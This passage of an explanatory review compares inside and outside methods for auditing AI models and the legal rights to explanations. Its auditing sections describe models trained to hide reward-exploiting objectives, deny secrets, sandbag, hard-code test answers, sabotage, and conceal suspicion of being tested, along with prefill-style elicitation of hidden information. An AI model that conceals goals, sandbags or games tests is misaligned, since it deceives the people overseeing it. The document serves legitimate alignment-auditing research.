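Researchers can test an explanation of a model's internals by changing the parts it describes, for example by replacing the Texas features behind the answer "Austin". If the answer changes, the altered part mattered, but other steps in the explanation could still be wrong.

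Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what they trained it to do, so they can check whether an investigator has correctly identified the behaviour or its origin in training. But they usually don't know which computations the training produced, so a correct answer doesn't establish the mechanism.

### The same auditor with and without the weights

The cleanest comparison has one investigator examine the same system twice, changing only the investigator's access to it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, did this with small neural networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a relationship in some networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then had to describe each network, using a calculator that ran its code. The calculator either held the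 network's weights or returned only the network's predictions.

Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 27 runs with access to the weights and all 12 runs without it, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. Another network was trained on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all three runs with access to the weights and all three without it.

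When Astra had no calculator and had to work from weights printed in its prompt, it succeeded with networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to compute mattered more than seeing the weights. They cite a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which reading a network's weights worked better than querying it, but that study's auditor had no tools and could make only a limited number of queries.

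These results concern output fidelity, since the scoring compared Astra's descriptions with the networks' predictions. In a separate test, Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two networks and reversed the signs of half of those units, which changed every weight but not the outputs. Astra reported the same relationships as before. It had used the weights to work out the function each network computed, much as it could have done by querying the networks.

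Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, moved on to classifiers trained on real stroke patients' records. They planted one flaw, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, in each of 24 models and mixed these with 8 clean models. Astra, using only queries, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written to look for those kinds of flaw found all 24.

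Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model, and on average these reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores. Liu and Yang repeated the audit for two clean neural networks with the weights available. For these two networks, the surrogates reproduced 95.1% of the variation with the weights and 94.7% without them.

The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, so few clinicians could read one. The lists of problems were also long. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but small. Another check found no sign in the model of 15% of the reported problems. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but a user would still have to verify each report.

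### Finding a hidden objective

Language models are much harder to describe completely, so researchers usually ask investigators to find one planted behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known contest. Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even when this made its answers worse.

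Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the training of a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model first read invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An investigator who sees chocolate in an omelette recipe has found a symptom, but winning the contest requires discovering that the model knows it is exploiting a bias.

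*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original contest found the objective. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier versions of the task depended crucially on access to the training data. An investigator can find the invented study by searching that data, without examining the model.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the contest many times. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use inside tools won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The inside tools and the data search were both key to winning, Anthropic found, which is some evidence for combining sources. But Anthropic also used this contest to develop the agent,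 so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

The inside tool may also have given the agents indirect access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that such agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. They therefore trained a new sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general text only. Each agent could chat with the model, and the researchers varied which other tools it had:

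- With no training data to search, agents that had the NLA could identify the root cause, something the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools.
- With all the training data to search, the NLA raised the success rate.
- With only the pretraining text to search, agents did well by searching for terms such as "reward model", and the NLA added nothing.

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search everything. The agents with full access assumed that the problem came from later stages of training and looked mainly there.

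In a typical success with the NLA, the agent combined both kinds of evidence. It prompted the model until the model added chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA descriptions of the activations, which linked the behaviour to known biases of reward models. The NLA helped agents explain the biases they had seen but didn't significantly increase how many they found. One caveat is that the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so it inherited some knowledge of the invented study even though its training text never mentioned the study.

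### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, each in four versions. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and half from documents that described it. Further training taught the models not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

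An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | Outside | 58.0% |
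| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | Outside | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | Outside | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | Outside | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Outside | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | Inside | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that generated many different prompts. Without it, the first three tools did no better than ordinary chat. The raw-text tool worked especially well on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs, possibly because those models had learned the behaviour from the same kind of text.

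Inside tools helped under some conditions. On models trained on documents and given the weaker protection against confessing, the five inside tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger protection, they averaged 3 to 4 percentage points below chat alone. On models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger protection, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

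Every agent could chat, so an agent with an inside tool had both inside and outside evidence. The experiment therefore shows that adding inside evidence to ordinary chat sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. No agent had both an inside tool and the best outside tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether that combination would beat the outside tool alone.

### Good tools that don't help the investigator

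A tool can reveal useful evidence when tested on its own without helping an investigator reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

Agents often didn't use the tools they had. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool without a helper, the agent never tried it. Tools also distracted agents from better strategies. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

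The agents could miss what good evidence meant. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents then asked general questions about coding.

In other cases the same tool was decisive. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, an activation oracle to 14, and writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper, to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No inside tool helped detect this, but when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated them.

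The agent in these experiments was fairly weak by current standards, so part of the gap may close as agents improve.

### Extracting secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third used information about the user's gender. A smaller language model had to guess each secret.

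Outside methods again worked best. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In a similar one, the model completed the user's message. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and for the user's gender, which a random guess would get right half the time. Inside tools also improved on reading the model's replies alone, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, in which case the activations may not reveal it.

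With ordinary prompts, where the model's replies contained clues, guesses were usually better when the guesser also received words or features read from the activations. Nearly every method failed when the researchers asked the model directly about the secret word. For these direct questions, the outside methods worked notably better if the model had to answer in another language or if the researchers added random noise to its activations.

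An earlier draft of the paper made the inside tools look much better. Almost all the training data for two of the models was related to the secret, which biased their activations towards it. The researchers later mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation to remove this advantage.

### Models that hide their abilities

Outside methods did badly in a contest about sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell the two groups apart using transcripts, prompts and probes, which are simple classifiers that check activations for signs of deception.

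The investigators classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three honest ones. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their answers looked like genuine mistakes. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But the distracting habits also caused false alarms, and the team couldn't tell when to trust the probes, so having both kinds of evidence helped little when they disagreed.

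In a second phase, the investigators could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. This method requires permission to change the weights, but the evidence it provides is how the outputs change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a related method that can reveal a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The paper leaves comparisons with other auditing methods to later work.

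Concealment was a large part of the difficulty. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and accused neither of two harmless models.

### Planted and natural behaviours

The way researchers train a behaviour into a model can determine how well a tool appears to work. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation was about the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

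Even so, inside tools revealed the same quirk far more easily in some models than in others. They often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real problems arise. They did much worse on most models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. If the usual ways of planting quirks make inside tools look too good, their losses to outside tools in AuditBench are even more striking. But those comparisons may also make outside tools look too good, because a real hidden behaviour might appear so rarely that no reasonable number of prompts would trigger it.

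Karvonen and colleagues tested inside tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An agent read a conversation and estimated whether a given change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved on reading the conversation alone, for either model studied or with agents from three model families.

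The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but didn't connect them. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. A planted quirk is easier to spot because it often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues let the agents read activations but not change them, so the result doesn't apply to interventions.

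They also question how much NLAs have helped in real investigations. In four published cases, including the model that answered English prompts in Russian, they found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

For these behaviours, anyone who can run the model can change the prompt and see what happens. Inside evidence could be more valuable when no such experiment settles the question, for example when a model may suspect that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading NLA descriptions at 50 random points in each response. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it.

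Nobody can check directly whether the model held such a suspicion. However, the NLA measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. It missed some cases in a test of whether the model would use blackmail. There, the model's own text revealed suspicion more often than the NLA did, apparently because the 50 points rarely included the short passage where the model wrote about it.

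## Who can obtain each kind of explanation, and who can understand it?

Being able to obtain an explanation is different from being able to understand it. A lender's readable rules are no use to an applicant who can't see them, and an engineer who can see every weight in a neural network may still not understand why it refused a loan. People often confuse the two when they assume that outside explanations are accessible and inside ones are not.

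### What each person can see

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses an applicant a loan. What people can find out about the decision depends on their position:

| Person | What they can usually see |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Their own data and the verdict |
| Outside auditor | The model's answers to as many queries as the bank allows |
| Court | Whatever it orders the parties to disclose, often with an expert to interpret it |
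| Developer | Weights, code, training data and logs |

The applicant has less than black-box access, because the bank won't let them submit a thousand altered applications and compare the answers. LIME, SHAP and most counterfactual methods need many queries, so the applicant depends on the bank or an auditor to run them. The bank may also have only black-box access if it bought the model from another company. If the bank uses a gated classifier, access also varies between applicants, because the readable rules cover only some of them.

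### Are queries enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. At the time, publicly known outside audits of the leading AI models had mostly relied on black-box access.

One of Casper and colleagues' main arguments is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to users' political views. Using only queries, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. White-box access would also let the auditor test whether the model's activations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. Casper and colleagues argue that if the activations don't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to either group. The strength of this evidence still depends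 on the quality of the test, since a weak classifier can miss information that the activations contain.

White-box access also lets auditors use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, and examine the model separately from the filters around it. They can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out harmful abilities that earlier training only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. They call this outside-the-box access, and it requires the developer to open its private records. Later auditing contests give clearer support for sharing training data than for tools that read activations, which often did worse than careful prompting.

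*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access, and the paper says their results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. The results match only if the system treats an auditor's queries like a customer's, and the attacks on LIME and SHAP showed that a company can build a system that treats them differently. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an audit needs more than black-box access.

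The main objection to deeper access is that an auditor could leak trade secrets or a model that others could misuse. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. A developer could keep the model on its own servers and run the auditors' analyses there, so that nobody outside can copy the weights. Alternatively, auditors could write their tests on a mock version of the model and data, which the developer would then run on the real ones. Neither arrangement is completely secure. For example, someone who obtained the products of weights and activations might be able to reconstruct the weights, so developers would need a way to dispute particular requests.

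Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear oversight, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine facilities in person. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those in financial auditing, could further deter leaks. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

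These proposals weaken the security objection, but developers have other reasons to refuse access. A thorough audit can expose poor performance or careless management and lead to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues therefore expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. They also warn that a weak audit can give the public unjustified confidence in a system.

### What an applicant can demand under EU law

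The main ruling on this question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that CK wasn't creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

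Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score, said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information suggested that CK was creditworthy, the opposite of the actual result. The explanation therefore lacked output fidelity, a basic requirement.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that the company disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The Court of Justice instead required a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK could understand which personal data the company had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.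 The company has to provide this explanation even if the system is complex.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation with queries alone. The ruling therefore gives applicants a right to an account of the decision, without a right to see the model's internals. But the words "actually applied" suggest that the account must match the real procedure as well as being plausible. Someone has to check that it does, and queries alone can't establish this, as the two lenders' programs showed.

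The ruling also requires a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A judge may therefore see a formula that the applicant never sees. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance like this.

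The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds two requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, this right applies even when a person makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made without human involvement.

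Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 requires anyone to hand over weights or activations. Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. A bank that bought its model may know only what the supplier has provided under Article 13, so if the supplier explains the model poorly, the applicant will probably get a poor explanation too.

The two articles also have different start dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. These dates apply to Article 13. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it is in a different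 chapter, which the amended list of dates in *Article 113* doesn't postpone. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear whether applicants can rely on it before December 2027.

### What IEEE 7001 asks for each audience

The engineering association IEEE published a voluntary standard, IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems. It distinguishes five audiences: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each has its own scale. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise the scale for end users:

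| Level | What the end user receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | General information about how the system works |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" questions |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation |

A manufacturer could reach level 4 with outside explanations alone. For example, a surrogate model could answer "why?" and "what if?" questions about a delivery robot. The scale describes which questions a user can ask, but not whether the answers are true. Winikoff and colleagues point to the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system. The example specifies levels 1 to 4 for clinicians, but not how the system should derive its explanations or whether they must match its actual reasons.

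The standard comes closer to requiring inside information for accident investigators, because it includes an event data recorder. Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger write in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers* that, for people involved in litigation, the standard emphasises records of how the developers built the system, such as risk assessments and audit trails.

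### What a court needs after an accident

Buiten and colleagues reason from the legal requirements, rather than from a survey of lawyers, about what would help a court decide who has to pay for harm caused by an autonomous system. A claimant suing the manufacturer generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. One suing the user generally has to prove that the user was at fault, for example by failing to watch the road, and that this caused the harm.

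Both kinds of claim need an explanation of what happened and why that a judge without technical training can follow. The court may also need what Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations, which are about the explanations the user received before and during the event. For example, if a self-driving car hits a cyclist after its driver ignores a warning, the driver may be at fault if the car displayed "take over now" ten seconds before the crash, but the manufacturer may be at fault if it displayed only a fault code. A record of the message would help the court decide even if nobody could explain the neural network that triggered it.

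Some legal questions can be answered without inside evidence. To decide whether an algorithm discriminates, a court may need to know how its decisions affect different groups, not whether its training data were biased. Similarly, failure rates across a fleet of cars can help show that a design is defective. Buiten and colleagues argue that courts don't always need to know exactly what happened inside a system to assign liability. They also argue that a manufacturer shouldn't escape liability by saying that nobody understands its AI, and should have to explain what it did about the system's unpredictability.

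Counterfactuals might be useful in court because they resemble the legal question of whether the harm would have happened anyway. But Buiten and colleagues warn that current counterfactual methods don't reliably distinguish causes from correlations. A claimant who relies on them could blame the wrong component and lose the case.

### The same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another

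An explanation that satisfies a judge may be useless to an engineer. Zednik (2019) accounts for this in *Solving the Black Box Problem* by treating opacity as a relation between a system and a person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had defined a system as opaque to someone at a given time if that person doesn't know everything relevant to explaining it. Zednik argues that what is relevant depends on the person's role.

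In Zednik's example of a bank, a teller enters applicants' details into a system that calculates the risk of lending to them. The teller needs to know what format to use for a date of birth. The employee who makes the final decision needs to know that a score of 0.794 means a high risk. An applicant needs to know which facts counted against them, and a regulator needs to know whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. Only the engineers need to know about the variables inside the model. A printout of the weights would leave the system opaque to almost everyone else.

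Zednik concludes that many people make a system transparent by "looking out" at the world it deals with, instead of looking inside it. For example, in an often-told and probably untrue story, a neural network learned to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones only because the enemy tanks in its training photographs stood under cloudy skies. A heat map that highlighted the clouds would reveal the problem to a soldier who knew nothing about neural networks.

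Zednik acknowledges that such a map helps only if the highlighted pixels look like something people recognise, and neural networks can rely on patterns that people have no name for. Even if the map highlights something recognisable, such as a tank, the soldier may assume that the network uses the tank's shape when it uses the colour of the mud on its tracks. Both outside and inside heat maps can mislead in this way, because they show where the relevant information is but not what it is.

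### When seeing the formula made people worse at catching mistakes

Even a fully transparent model can mislead its users. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were divided at random into five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The others had a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment, and either showed its formula or hid it. The four versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, after rounding, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. The two-feature formula was:

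price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Participants first guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own price estimate. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. They were also more confident in the model than people given the eight-feature version with its formula hidden, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than that group did, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

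The researchers invented the last apartment so that the formula would overprice it. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the formula priced it at $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would have been $816,000, because the formula adds the full amount for each extra bathroom, even where a buyer would have little use for one. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

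Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people shown the formula again corrected the model less than people who weren't, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

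In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. Their own estimates also strayed furthest from those predictions on ordinary apartments and had the largest errors. This supports the Court of Justice's view that a complex formula isn't a sufficient explanation. Winikoff's finding that people trusted systems more after shorter explanations is consistent with that view, though trust is not the same as understanding.

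The participants were members of the public working with one simple kind of model, so doctors or loan officers might respond differently. The formula was also very useful to the researchers, who could see from the $350,000 per bathroom where the model would go wrong. This would have been harder to discover with queries. Transparency seems to help people who have time to look for a model's weaknesses more than it helps people who have to make one decision after another.

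### Six systems on one scoresheet

The scoresheet that Winikoff and colleagues developed records several of these differences separately. It asks whether outsiders can get the source code and training data and talk to the developers, what kinds of question the system can answer, and whether people have to construct the answers by hand. It also asks how reliably the explanations reflect the system's actual reasons, and how anyone knows. Winikoff and colleagues completed it for six systems:

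| System | Do explanations reflect the actual reasons? | How a person gets one |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending activities in a city | Not reliably | By asking |
| Generator of medical scans | It doesn't explain individual images | Only a confidence score is available |
| Planner for a service robot | Yes, they come from its log | Developers put them together by hand |
| Simulated search-and-rescue drones with goals and plans | Yes, they come from logs | Automatically |
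| Teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning | Yes, they come from the learned policies | Automatically, about likely behaviour rather than one event |
| Taxi scheduler with a planner and learned parts | Yes for the planner; the part that learned low-level actions gives none | Developers put them together by hand |

These results show that inside explanations, like outside ones, can be accessible. ChatGPT's explanations are outputs that anyone can obtain and read, but they are the least reliable in the table. The drones' explanations come from inside the system, and a user can get them without help. Inside explanations of this kind can also be plain. In an example that the paper quotes from earlier work, a travel assistant recommends the bus because no bicycle is available, the traveller has money, and the bus is faster than walking. The service robot's log is as faithful as the drones'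 explanations, but the robot's users need a developer to turn it into an explanation.

Outside explanations can also be very hard to read. A doctor could obtain one of GPT-6 Astra's long surrogates for a stroke-risk model more easily than the model's weights, but would hardly understand it any better.

So far, only Winikoff and colleagues have used the scoresheet. Its reliability rating may also overstate how reliable logs are, since a log can record a goal that didn't cause the action. The paper suggests catching some of these errors by looking for two situations in which the system behaves differently but its explanation mentions only what they have in common. If a hospital robot swerves in one corridor and drives straight on in another, and there is a crowd in both, "I was avoiding the crowd" can't be the whole explanation. A nurse could notice this without seeing the robot's software.
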